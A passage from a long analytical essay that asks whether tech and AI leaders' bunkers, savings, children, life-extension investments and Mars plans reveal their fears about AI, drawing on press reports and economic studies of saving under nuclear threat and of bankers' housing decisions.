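| Sam Altman | Weapons, gold, medicine, gas masks and remote land | His own words in the *New Yorker*, 2016 | A lab-made virus, AI that attacks people, nuclear war |
| Ilya Sutskever | A bunker for OpenAI's scientists, proposed in 2023 | People who heard him, in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* | Governments that want the technology |
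| Mark Zuckerberg | A 5,000-square-foot underground shelter in Hawaii | Planning documents and anonymous workers, in *Wired*, 2023 | None |
| Peter Thiel | A New Zealand passport and a building project there | Official decisions on both | None directly |

#### Altman's supplies

Altman's preparations are the best documented because he described them himself. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, quotes the list Altman gave the *New Yorker*: guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Big Sur is a thinly populated stretch of the Californian coast. Harrison Dupré presents this as a stockpile for "AI-inflicted armageddon", although Altman's quoted words don't mention AI.

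His fears were broader than that. According to blue News' *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*, he worried about a killer virus modified in a laboratory, an AI that attacks humans, and nuclear powers fighting over scarce resources. His supplies fit the virus and the war much better than the AI, since nothing on the list would be much use against a hostile AI in particular. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, which is useful after a nuclear explosion. Guns and gold might help if the police and the banks stopped working.

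In 2023 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* asked Sam Altman on stage whether AI worried him so much that he had a bunker. He replied that he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and didn't explain what they were. He added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," and called the question ridiculous (Business Insider). blue News quotes a similar remark in which he called his preparations a nice hobby. In 2025 he said he had reinforced basements.

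These statements are consistent, because Altman prepares for disasters in which a basement would help and thinks it would be useless if AI went badly wrong. The statements don't prove what he believes, but he could have told Stern that AI was safe if he had wanted to calm the audience. He might also like remote places. Fortune reported in February 2026 that he relaxes on weekends at a ranch without mobile phone service.

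#### Sutskever's proposal

Sutskever told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) traces the remark to Hao's book, for which she interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees. People who were there also remembered him saying that entering the bunker would be optional. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI replied to *Fortune*'s request for comment, which the magazine sent outside office hours. The BBC notes that it is unclear whom he meant by "we". There is no sign that anyone built the bunker.

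Sutskever said the scientists who built AGI would need protection because it would be so powerful that governments everywhere would want it. He seems to have been thinking of threats from people, such as kidnapping, sabotage or war. A bunker might help against those, but it would make little sense as protection from an AI that could kill everyone on Earth, as Sutskever probably realized.

His remark is therefore better evidence of how soon he expected AGI than of how much he feared extinction. He must have thought AGI was possible within the working lives of the people in the room, and that governments would recognise its value. According to the BBC, he had become increasingly convinced by that summer that scientists were close to building it. A researcher who heard him talk about the bunker told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture",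 which suggests at least as much awe as dread.

He wasn't speaking to investors or reporters, so he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. But he talked about a bunker without spending money on one, and a leader may say such things to persuade his staff that their work is momentous. His words alone are therefore weak evidence that he feared AI.

#### Zuckerberg's shelter

Zuckerberg began work on Koolau Ranch, his 1,400-acre estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, as early as 2014, according to the BBC. *Wired* reported in December 2023 that the plans included an underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch with a ladder, and what appeared to be a blast-resistant door of metal and concrete. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound* (Smith, 2024) notes that the shelter would be more than twice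 the size of the average American family home. *Wired* put the cost of the whole compound at roughly $270 million, though some later articles imply that the shelter alone cost that much.

There is good evidence of the shelter's existence and size, but not of its purpose. Workers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Zuckerberg's team forbade different construction crews from talking to each other. The workers who told *Wired* about a "postapocalyptic bunker" or a vast underground city were guessing. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Zuckerberg in 2024 whether it was a doomsday bunker, he said no, it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement".

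That description is too modest for a room with a blast-resistant door. Still, rich people have ordinary reasons to want such a place in Hawaii. A hurricane devastated Kauai in 1992, and an estate with its own power and food would be much more comfortable after the next one. Zuckerberg has not named any danger, so an observer who says he is hiding from AI is guessing at his motive.

His houses in Palo Alto, California, have caused a similar dispute. He reportedly spent $110 million on 11 properties there and apparently added 7,000 square feet of underground space. The building permits list this space as basements, but some neighbours call it a bunker (BBC).

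#### Thiel's passport and plans

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, doesn't run an AI laboratory, but he appears in nearly every article on this subject. New Zealand made him a citizen in 2011 after he had spent twelve days there, although applicants normally need about 1,350. According to blue News, he got the passport through a rarely used exception, in return for investments and a donation of a million after the Christchurch earthquake.

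Thiel later planned a complex at Lake Wanaka with room for 24 guests, but the local council refused permission because it would have spoiled the landscape. Blue News calls the project a luxury bunker, though a holiday lodge could equally have room for 24 guests. The BBC reports that Altman once speculated about joining Thiel at a property in New Zealand if there was a global disaster, so at least one friend saw the country as a refuge.

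Thiel has since bought a six-bedroom villa in Buenos Aires for $12 million, which the *New York Times* described as a "plan B". Watson's *Les milliardaires de la tech fuient l'Apocalypse* cites several sources who say that over dinner in Buenos Aires he talks about the "Antichrist", by which he means a future totalitarian world government. Ziua News' *Der Spiegel* (2026) adds that he has argued in private lectures that attempts to restrain AI could lead to a dictatorship. If these accounts are right, he may have bought the villa because he fears the people who want to stop AI, rather than AI itself. He may also have bought it because he likes Argentina's current government or its taxes.

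#### Rumours about other people

Some names are on the lists with hardly any evidence. Smith repeats rumours that Bill Gates has underground areas beneath all his homes and that Musk has something similar, but no document or statement supports them. Business Insider mentions Amazon founder Jeff Bezos because he spent $79 million on a second mansion on Indian Creek, a Miami island with its own police force and golf course, but says it is unclear whether the purchase has anything to do with doomsday.

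The BBC and blue News articles don't list Dario Amodei, who has given one of the highest risk estimates of any AI chief executive. Zuckerberg, who has given no estimate, has the largest reported shelter. We wouldn't expect this pattern if shelters mainly reflected fear of AI, though the sample is too small to prove anything and Zuckerberg is also far richer than Amodei.

### What was new in *Der Spiegel*'s report

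The cover story of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* on 27 November 2026 revived the subject. According to UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order*, the article calls technology billionaires "artificial intelligence dictators" and is mostly about their political power, with shelters mentioned as a detail. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång* quotes the line most popular with other newspapers, about a handful of cowboys from America's wild tech west who are preparing for a possible end of civilisation.

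The shelters in the story are familiar. Ziua News says the magazine dates Altman's supplies to 2016 and includes Zuckerberg's comparison of his shelter to a basement. Omni also mentions California Forever, a city for 400,000 people that it says the investor Marc Andreessen is building in Solano County. A city that large would be poorly suited to hiding from the collapse of society.

Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* reports that AI developers are apparently modelling a large cyberattack that would knock out the financial system, the internet, power stations and the water supply at the same time. This may be new, and it links to AI more directly than anything in the bunker stories, because current models are good at finding weaknesses in software. But a responsible company would also model such an attack if its product could help someone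 carry it out. Life.ru mentions no executive who bought supplies because of the results.

### What the owners say they fear

Much of what people believe about billionaires' bunkers comes from a January 2017 *New Yorker* article by Evan Osnos. Most of the people in it feared other people. One was Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, who bought five wooded acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest in the spring of 2016 and brought in generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Doomsday prep for the super rich* (2017), he said that a society which loses its founding myth "descends into chaos". He thought he would have to form a local militia because one man alone could not hold off a roving mob.

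Robert Johnson, then president of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (2017), told Osnos about hedge-fund managers who wanted bolt-holes in New Zealand in case American society broke down. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, disapproved of such preparations. In an extract titled *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), he says he likes to shut down conversations about them at parties by telling people that they are worried about "the pitchforks" and asking, "How much money have you donated to your local homeless shelter?" He considered every fear artificial except the one about inequality.

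When Osnos appeared on American public radio, the host listed what survivalists feared: politics, the economy, the environment, water shortages, the weather, dirty bombs and nuclear war (Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*). AI wasn't on her list. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff heard a similar list from five very rich men who flew him to a desert resort in 2017 to ask how to survive the end of civilisation. They called it "The Event", which could be environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, an unstoppable virus or a computer hack that "takes everything down".

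More recent buyers mention war. Martin Varsavsky, a technology entrepreneur close to Thiel, sees his ranch in western Argentina as a possible refuge in a third world war because, he says, Argentina would be spared if a nuclear war destroyed the northern hemisphere. That reason doesn't depend on any view about AI, although Watson presents him and Thiel as building refuges from their own creations.

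#### Evidence that some billionaires do fear AI

Rushkoff now gives a different account. In *I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni* (Abgottspon, 2026), he says that some of AI's most important promoters are "almost in panic". The billionaire founder of a successful social media platform told him that he was deleting all his traces from the internet in case a future superintelligence read them as hostile. The founder no longer posts anything negative about AI, because it might use this against him once it is in charge. When Rushkoff objected that a truly all-knowing intelligence would hardly need to read his posts, the founder just swore.

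If the story is true, it is much better evidence of fear of AI than any bunker, since few people would delete their posts for that reason unless they were worried about AI. But the founder is anonymous, and Rushkoff has long criticized these men and has written a book about their escape plans. The fear is also odd, because a man who worries about how a superintelligence will judge his old posts must expect to be alive when it reads them.

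In the same interview, Rushkoff says that technology billionaires are building bunkers with fire trenches to keep out attackers. The trenches might stop a crowd, but they wouldn't stop a computer program. Rushkoff has long said that his hosts want to get away from other people. In his essay for Blätter, he writes that for them, the only purpose of future technology was to help them escape from the rest of us.

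#### AI could also cause the disasters they prepare for

Fear of AI is hard to separate from owners' other fears, because AI could lead to the bioterrorism and job losses that Amodei warns about, or help a hacker bring about The Event. Someone who told Osnos in 2017 that he feared a pandemic may now fear an AI-assisted one, and he would need the same house and supplies for either.

The dates of these purchases offer a little evidence about the buyers' motives. García Martínez bought his land more than six years before ChatGPT. SFist (2017) already called apocalypse compounds the new vacation homes and described a fifteen-storey block of luxury flats in an old missile silo in Kansas. Clyde Scott of Rising S, a company that builds luxury bunkers, told Business Insider in 2021 that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the previous five years. Current AI systems can't explain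 that boom in orders, though the pandemic and American politics might.

An early date doesn't rule out fear of AI. Zuckerberg's estate dates from 2014, but he may have decided to put a shelter under it later, and Altman had already founded OpenAI when he listed his supplies. And if an owner with an old refuge became terrified of AI last year, he may not have needed to buy anything that would reveal it.

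### Security against attackers

The heads of AI companies have another reason to want strong doors and private land: people might attack them. Someone attacked Altman's home in 2026. Thiel's guards accompany his children even on car journeys, according to blue News. A reinforced basement is a sensible place to wait for the police during an attack, so someone could want one regardless of their beliefs about superintelligence.

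Protection from attackers looks a lot like preparation for doomsday, because both call for walls, guards, backup power, and builders who keep the details secret. Zuckerberg would have wanted secrecy at Koolau Ranch just as much if he was worried about burglars, since a safe room is less safe once its details are public. The secrecy nevertheless made people suspect that he was planning for the apocalypse.

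The 2026 attack can't explain what Altman said he owned in 2016 or the basements he had in 2025, but it does make future purchases harder to interpret. If he builds a proper bunker next year, the attack may be the reason, and an observer who takes the bunker as a sign of fear of AI will probably be wrong.

As the public becomes more afraid of AI, or angrier about lost jobs, the people who build it are in more danger. An executive who thinks AI is perfectly safe may therefore hire guards, and his spending on them would reflect what he thinks about the public's mood.

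### How likely must a disaster be before a shelter is worth buying?

The threshold is very low for a billionaire. In an illustration with invented figures, a shelter costs 0.1% of its owner's wealth and cuts his chance of dying in the disaster from 100% to 50%. He would pay half his wealth to escape certain death, and proportionately less for a smaller improvement in his chances.

- Escaping certain death is worth 50% of his wealth to him.
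- Halving his chance of death is worth half as much, or 25% of his wealth, if the disaster happens.
- If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the shelter is worth *p* × 25% of his wealth to him today.
- He should buy it if *p* × 25% is more than 0.1%, which means if *p* is above 0.4%.

The 0.4% covers the whole period in which he might use the shelter. Over thirty years, that is about a 1 in 7,500 chance each year. Someone who thinks such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in that time should readily buy the shelter.

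The assumed cost is realistic for the very rich. *Wired* estimated the cost of Zuckerberg's compound at $270 million, about 0.11% of the $243 billion that he and Priscilla Chan had in July 2025. That estimate includes mansions and guest houses, so the shelter itself presumably costs him well under 0.1%. For Altman, who has about $3 billion of investments, 0.1% would be about $3 million.

The other assumptions are generous to the shelter. In the table, each row changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

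| Change to the example | The shelter is worth buying if the disaster is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The owner has only an even chance of getting inside | 0.8% |
| The disaster would kill only one in ten people without shelters | 4% |
| The shelter cuts the chance of death by a twentieth, not by half | 4% |
| The extra cost is 0.01% of wealth, because the owner wanted the house anyway | 0.04% |
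| The shelter costs 10% of the owner's wealth | 40% |

Owners may struggle to reach or keep their bunkers because they depend on pilots and guards. The blogger who republished the Institute for New Economic Thinking's article passed on a former private equity partner's observation that the owners in Osnos's story worried a lot about their pilots. A pilot could fly his own family out and leave his employer stranded, so owners promise seats to the pilot's relatives as well. Rushkoff's five hosts spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once money was worthless. They considered disciplinary collars, and food stores with combination locks that only they could open. They had reason to worry, because a billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC's reporter that in a real emergency the security team would get rid of the boss and then take the bunker themselves.

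Rushkoff also doubts that a bunker would work for long. In his book, as covered by Business Insider, he argues that closed ecosystems are fragile and contamination is likely, so the chance of protection is slim. For an owner who agrees with him, the relevant row is something like the 4% one. That is a higher threshold, and a person could reasonably think a disaster of this kind is less than 4% likely.

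#### What a purchase shows about the buyer's view of AI

Three hypothetical billionaires all face the original threshold of 0.4%, and all put the chance of a deadly war or pandemic at 2%. Carla thinks AI is harmless. David thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes a disaster he could survive underground. Erik thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone, including people in shelters.

All three should buy a shelter. Carla and Erik would buy theirs for the same reason, since a shelter can't protect Erik from the extra thing he fears. David has more reason to buy than either of them, but he would buy one even without his worry about AI. AI changes the decision only for someone whose other worries fall below the threshold, which is rare because the threshold is only 0.4%.

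The threshold works better as a test of what people say. We can reasonably doubt a billionaire who says there is no chance of any disaster and then spends tens of millions of dollars on a blast-proof room he uses for nothing else, but no AI leader fits that description.

Not owning a shelter also reveals little. By this arithmetic nearly every billionaire should have one, and many don't. Some may think, like Rushkoff, that it wouldn't work, or, like Levchin, that the money would do more good spent on preventing the disaster. An AI leader without a shelter may also agree with Altman that nothing would help.

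### How common is preparation?

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed in a 2017 *New Yorker* interview that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance" (IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*). Such insurance could include a second home in a pleasant country. He explained that saying you are buying a house in New Zealand is "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". The BBC later gave his guess as about half of the super-wealthy, a much larger group.

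Hoffman's guess counts against the idea that a refuge shows fear of AI, though journalists often quote it in support. Few billionaires can have been seriously worried about AI in 2017. Suppose that a tenth of them were, and that all of those had a refuge. For half of the whole group to have one, as Hoffman guessed, about 44% of the others must have had one too. The likelihood ratio is then 100 divided by 44, or about 2.3. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone feared AI would raise that to 69% on learning that the person had a refuge.

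That is the strongest evidence a refuge could provide on those figures. It is much more likely that only some of the frightened billionaires had one. If 55% of them did, so did about 49% of the rest, and the ratio falls to 1.1, the same as for the invented executive who bought a country retreat. But the argument depends on Hoffman's guess. If the true share was 5%, a refuge would be more unusual and might be stronger evidence about the person who bought it.

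Ordinary people prepare for disasters too. Business Insider reports that fallout shelters became common in America in the 1950s and 1960s, when the government urged citizens to prepare for nuclear war. A family that built one probably spent far more than 0.1% of its wealth on it, so the shelter was better evidence of fear than a billionaire's bunker is now.

Switzerland has gone much further. It has more than 360,000 shelters, enough for the whole population, and in 2006 they had places for 114% of residents. A place costs about 1,500 francs on average, blue News reports. For someone with 150,000 francs, that is 1% of their wealth, and the threshold in the example would be 4%. But the Swiss don't have to make that calculation, because the law has required shelters since 1963. The head of a Swiss AI company could therefore have a bunker under his flat without fearing a catastrophe.

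## What do retirement savings, children and life-extension plans show?

A person can think catastrophe fairly likely and still have good reasons to save for old age. A pension still looks like a better test of fear than a bunker, because someone who expected the world to end within ten years would have little reason to save.

### How much should the risk reduce saving?

A risk spread over a decade is much smaller in any one year. If the risk is *h* every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. A 10% risk over ten years therefore means a yearly risk of about 1.05%, a 25% risk means about 2.8%, and a 50% risk means about 6.7%.

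Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and that the danger will then be over. The expected value of her retirement money falls by a tenth. If her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves, each dollar she saves is still worth $1.35 on average, before any investment return. The risk would have to be above a third to cancel out the employer's contribution, so she should keep saving.

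The risk matters more if it continues at the same rate after the first decade. In the table, the researcher earns $200,000 a year after tax, and her lifetime wealth, including all her future pay, is $4 million. She has logarithmic utility, discounts the future by 2% a year for ordinary impatience, and ignores the chance of dying from anything else. Under these assumptions, she should spend a fixed share of her lifetime wealth each year, and that share is larger when the risk is higher.

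| Risk over ten years | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving thirty years | Best spending this year | Saved from $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | $121,000 | $79,000 |
| 25% | 2.8% | 42% | $191,000 | $9,000 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 12.5% | $343,000 | Nothing; she borrows |

A researcher who agreed with the top of Dario Amodei's range for the risk of catastrophe should save almost nothing if she thought the danger would never pass, but much more if she thought it would pass within ten years. An observer who knows only her public estimate can't predict how much she will save.

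This test works only for people who might run out of money. Under the same model, an Anthropic founder who put the risk at 25% a decade should spend nearly $1 billion this year, far more than he could use.

### Fear and hope are both reasons not to save

The best-known person who says he has stopped saving for retirement because of AI is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*).

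Soares's choice fits a very high estimate of the risk. If he is wrong, it could leave him with much less money in old age, and he can't easily make up for the missed years because the law limits annual contributions to these accounts. That potential loss makes his choice better evidence of his beliefs than a warning. But outsiders know about it only because he told a journalist, and he may have other savings.

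The same article reports a similar but more ambiguous rationale from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He expected a world in which "everything is fully automated" by the time he could use a retirement fund, and added, "if we're around". Futurism's *AI Death Cult* turned this into a prediction that humanity would be gone by his retirement. Hendrycks allowed for that possibility, but he might also not need a pension in a fully automated world where people survive.

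Elon Musk told the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robotics would end scarcity, Fortune reported. A fuller quotation in IBTimes UK shows that he said this would hold only if his predictions came true. Musk puts the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%, but he didn't give that as the reason to stop saving.

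If Musk's advice on retirement saving is wrong, he loses nothing, but a nurse who follows it could be poor at 70. The economist Allison Schrager calls herself an AI optimist and owns shares through an index fund, but she replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

An observer can't tell from people's retirement savings whether they fear catastrophe or hope for abundance, because both beliefs can lead to the same savings. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone will be dead by the time she retires, and another thinks there is a 60% chance that everything will be free by then. Both expect to need their savings in only 40% of futures, so they have the same reason to save. So does someone who sees a 30% chance of each outcome.

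Many people also fail to save because they are short of money or keep putting it off. Suppose that half of worried AI employees and 40% of unworried ones don't save for retirement. Learning that an employee doesn't save would then raise the probability that he is worried from 50% to only 56%. Soares's explanation for not saving is much stronger evidence of his beliefs than his lack of savings.

### Did fear of nuclear war make people save less?

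The Cold War offers the best evidence on whether people save less when they fear that everyone might die. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. Most Americans expected such a war to be nuclear, and in some surveys as many as 60% thought their own chances of surviving it were poor.

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close its editors think the world is to nuclear war. He found that people saved much less when the threat was higher, but he didn't consider his tests conclusive. He later repeated the exercise with other measures of the threat in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). Such studies have trouble separating the effect of fear from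 the effects of other changes in America over the same decades, such as those in taxes, inflation and pensions.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1988) used Gallup polls from twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984 that asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from zero to ten. Slemrod compared the share of people in each country who put the chance at 50% or more with the country's net private saving rate.

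Before Slemrod controlled for other factors, a country where the share of fearful people was ten percentage points higher saved about 2.5 points less of its income. The gap grew to 4.1 points when he controlled for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked. The version he published in 1990 covers nineteen countries and has the same estimate.

The result depends heavily on the larger countries, which Slemrod gave more weight because he considered their averages more reliable. When he counted every country equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the United States, which had both high fear and low saving, hardly changed the main result.

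The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. If an extra 10% of the population became fearful and nobody else changed their behaviour, those people would each have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. Most of the countries saved less than 20% of their income. Everyone in the more fearful countries may have been more afraid, including people who put the risk below 50%. Or those countries may have differed in some other way that reduced saving, which twenty data points can't rule out.

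Surveys of individuals are more useful because they compare people who live under the same taxes and pension system. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, had increased their saving less, and planned to save less in future relative to what they already saved. This remained true after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

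The survey had only 431 respondents, according to Chow and colleagues, who mistakenly describe it as linking fear with more saving. It can't show that fear caused the low saving, because some people may have saved little for other reasons and then used the danger of war as an excuse. The Cold War was also ending by 1990, so the results may not apply to people who think the danger is growing.

Not every study agrees. Slemrod reports that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey had earlier found no consistent link between fear and national saving in several advanced countries, though they did find one among individual Americans who saved. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2019 American survey in which people pessimistic about how long they would live tended to save less.

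Fear of a shared catastrophe probably reduces saving somewhat. But these studies compare group averages, and people's savings differ for so many other reasons that we can't use the studies to tell which individuals are afraid.

### What do interest rates show about investors' beliefs?

Interest rates combine the saving decisions of millions of people, so they may reveal what investors as a group believe about AI. Fear of extinction and hope of abundance should both push rates up, according to the earlier formula for the real interest rate.

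In Chow and colleagues' simplest example, the real interest rate is 2% when consumption grows by 1% a year, and it would rise to 31% if AI raised growth to 30% a year. In an earlier forum post, they pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

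The link between growth and interest rates also appears in real data, but it is weaker than in this example. When professional forecasters in 89 countries raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. Even with that smaller effect, expected growth of 30% would raise rates by around 15 points, which would be easy to notice. But forecasters never predicted such high growth for any country in the data, and changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates.

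Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields gives a more direct test of the theory. They sorted the 30 AI releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. A release counted as good news about AI progress if the forecast date for general AI moved closer around that time, and bad news if it moved further away. If investors thought faster progress made either abundance or extinction more likely, yields should have risen on good news, but they fell most clearly around the good-news releases.

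In their simplest model, faster progress would therefore have made investors expect slower growth, or think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. The size of the change is also uncertain. The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which used only 15 releases, estimated that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by about 0.21 percentage points per release, roughly twice the later estimate.

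Yields may have fallen for reasons unrelated to either extreme. If AI makes wealthy people richer, they may put some of the extra money into safe bonds. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation linked to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Neither explanation would easily account for that difference.

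Economists don't agree on which way interest rates should move, either. In Maresca's 2025 model, rates rise substantially before transformative AI arrives, but in his later model they fall. In the later paper's abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution, he advises caution about using long-term bonds to infer expectations of AI. Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated what AI will do to interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026).

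Low long-term rates are therefore some, but not strong, evidence that most investors don't expect extinction or unlimited wealth soon. They are even weaker evidence of what AI leaders expect, because those leaders own a tiny share of the world's bonds and may think other investors are wrong.

### Why would someone who fears extinction have children?

Parenthood is poor evidence of what AI leaders expect, because most adults have children whatever they think about the future. If 80% of unworried executives and 75% of worried ones become parents, learning that an executive has a child would lower the probability that he is worried from 50% to 48%.

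Sam Altman became a father in February 2025, nearly two years after he signed the statement on extinction. He has talked about fatherhood publicly with obvious delight, and he sounds hopeful about his children's future. On OpenAI's podcast that June, he said they would never be smarter than AI but would grow up far more capable than his own generation. Altman calls the odds of extinction very low, so having a child doesn't conflict with anything he has said about the risk.

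Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% and has had many children, several of them since he began warning about AI. He has also said that falling birth rates threaten civilisation, and joked in 2022 that he was doing his best to help with the "underpopulation crisis". Someone with that view might have more children because he is worried about humanity's future.

Even a much higher risk doesn't make having children irrational. A parent who accepts the top of Amodei's range for the next ten years still thinks a newborn has a 75% chance of reaching age ten, leaving other dangers aside. In 1800, roughly four in ten of the world's children died before age five. People had fewer ways to avoid pregnancy then, but many surely wanted children despite knowing they might lose them.

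A parent might also think that a short, happy life is worth living. If a child has eight good years before a catastrophe that kills everyone, the parent may see those years as a gift rather than a wrong to the child. Other people would find it unbearable to bring a child into that danger, even at a 5% risk. Both groups may agree completely about AI and differ about what parents owe their children.

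People rarely decide whether to have children by calculation. They may want a child because their partner does, because they are getting older, or because they have always imagined being a parent. An executive without children may not want any, or may be unable to have them, so his childlessness isn't evidence that he fears catastrophe either.

### Altman's hopes for a longer life

Altman's known spending on extending life far exceeds his known spending on preparing for disaster. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that he had provided all of the $180 million that Retro Biosciences launched with in 2022. The company hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. Altman told the magazine that he had put essentially all his available money into Retro and the fusion company Helion.

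Altman's $180 million investment in Retro is consistent with believing that AI poses a substantial risk of extinction, though it would be an odd choice for someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone before the treatments were ready. If he thought there was a 25% chance of extinction before Retro succeeded, a treatment that added ten years to his life would still give him seven and a half on average. He was already rich, and had few other ways to spend the money that could give him anything as valuable.

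Altman's investment in Retro suggests great hope about AI more than a lack of worry about its dangers. Someone who expects AI to speed up biology has a reason to own a company that could use it, and OpenAI has since worked with Retro on a model for designing proteins. A strong wish to live longer might also make Altman more willing to accept risks from AI. In Nick Bostrom's calculation, a cure for ageing justifies launching AI even when doing so is very dangerous.

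Retro could also make him richer, and investing for profit isn't evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. Only his wish to be alive to use the treatments depends on that risk, and outsiders can't tell how much of the $180 million he would have invested for profit alone.

Altman's payment to Nectome is much weaker evidence. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he was one of 25 people who had paid the start-up $10,000 to join a waiting list. Nectome wanted to preserve brains well enough that future scientists might recreate their owners' minds in a computer. The procedure would kill the customer, so the company planned to offer it to people who were already dying. Altman told the magazine that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

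The deposit was refundable, so joining the list cost him little more than the interest. Even if he lost the full $10,000, it would be the same share of his $3 billion as 33 cents is of $100,000. A tiny chance that the procedure would work and that somebody would be around to revive him would be reason enough to pay, so even someone who thought extinction was 90% likely could make the same payment.

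### Is Mars an escape from AI?

Musk himself has linked his plans for Mars to fear of AI. According to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, he told Demis Hassabis that people needed to settle Mars partly to have somewhere to go if AI turned against humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

Hassabis's objection is a good one. Distance might protect a settlement on Mars, and so preserve humanity, if an asteroid strike, nuclear war or pandemic devastated Earth. But a hostile AI that could wipe out eight billion people could probably also send a spacecraft to Mars, or take over the computers that keep the settlers alive. Mars is therefore a better hedge against the disasters billionaires build bunkers for than against a superintelligence.

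Musk also wanted to go to Mars before he became known for warning about AI. He founded SpaceX with that ambition in 2002, 13 years before he helped start OpenAI. The company's rockets launch satellites that bring in a lot of money, so he doesn't have to give up much wealth to pursue Mars. An observer can't tell how much of SpaceX he built out of concern for humanity and how much he would have built anyway, for profit or because he loves rockets.

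The timing makes fear of AI an even less likely explanation. In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would focus first on building a city on the Moon, because one on Mars would take more than twenty years. He has repeatedly predicted that AI will overtake humans within a few years. If he is right about both, a city on Mars won't be ready by the time AI overtakes humans.

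## How reliable is such evidence, and what would be better?

Stories about AI leaders' shares, shelters and children are a poor guide to what people in the industry believe, because they cover a dozen or so people whom reporters found interesting. Economists have studied the private choices of bankers, executives and company insiders much more carefully.

### Did bankers see the housing crash coming?

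After American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that bankers had seen the collapse coming and kept selling mortgage investments anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what bankers did with their own homes. A home is a large part of most people's wealth, and bankers' jobs don't require them to buy one, so they have good reason to act on what they think about house prices.

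The researchers picked 400 people who had registered for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were mid-level managers who priced and traded securitised mortgages, which are home loans bundled together and sold to investors. The researchers compared this group with 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar firms and also earned bonuses but didn't cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age in the same places who didn't specialise in property. Public records showed when each person bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010.

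If the managers knew a crash was coming, they should have differed from the analysts and lawyers in four ways:

- They should have sold homes, or moved to cheaper ones, in 2004–2006.
- They should have avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.
- Their trades should have earned them more over the decade.
- Any homes they did buy should have been cheaper relative to their income.

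Cheng and colleagues found little sign of any of these, although their income data were patchy.

| | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and upgrades bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
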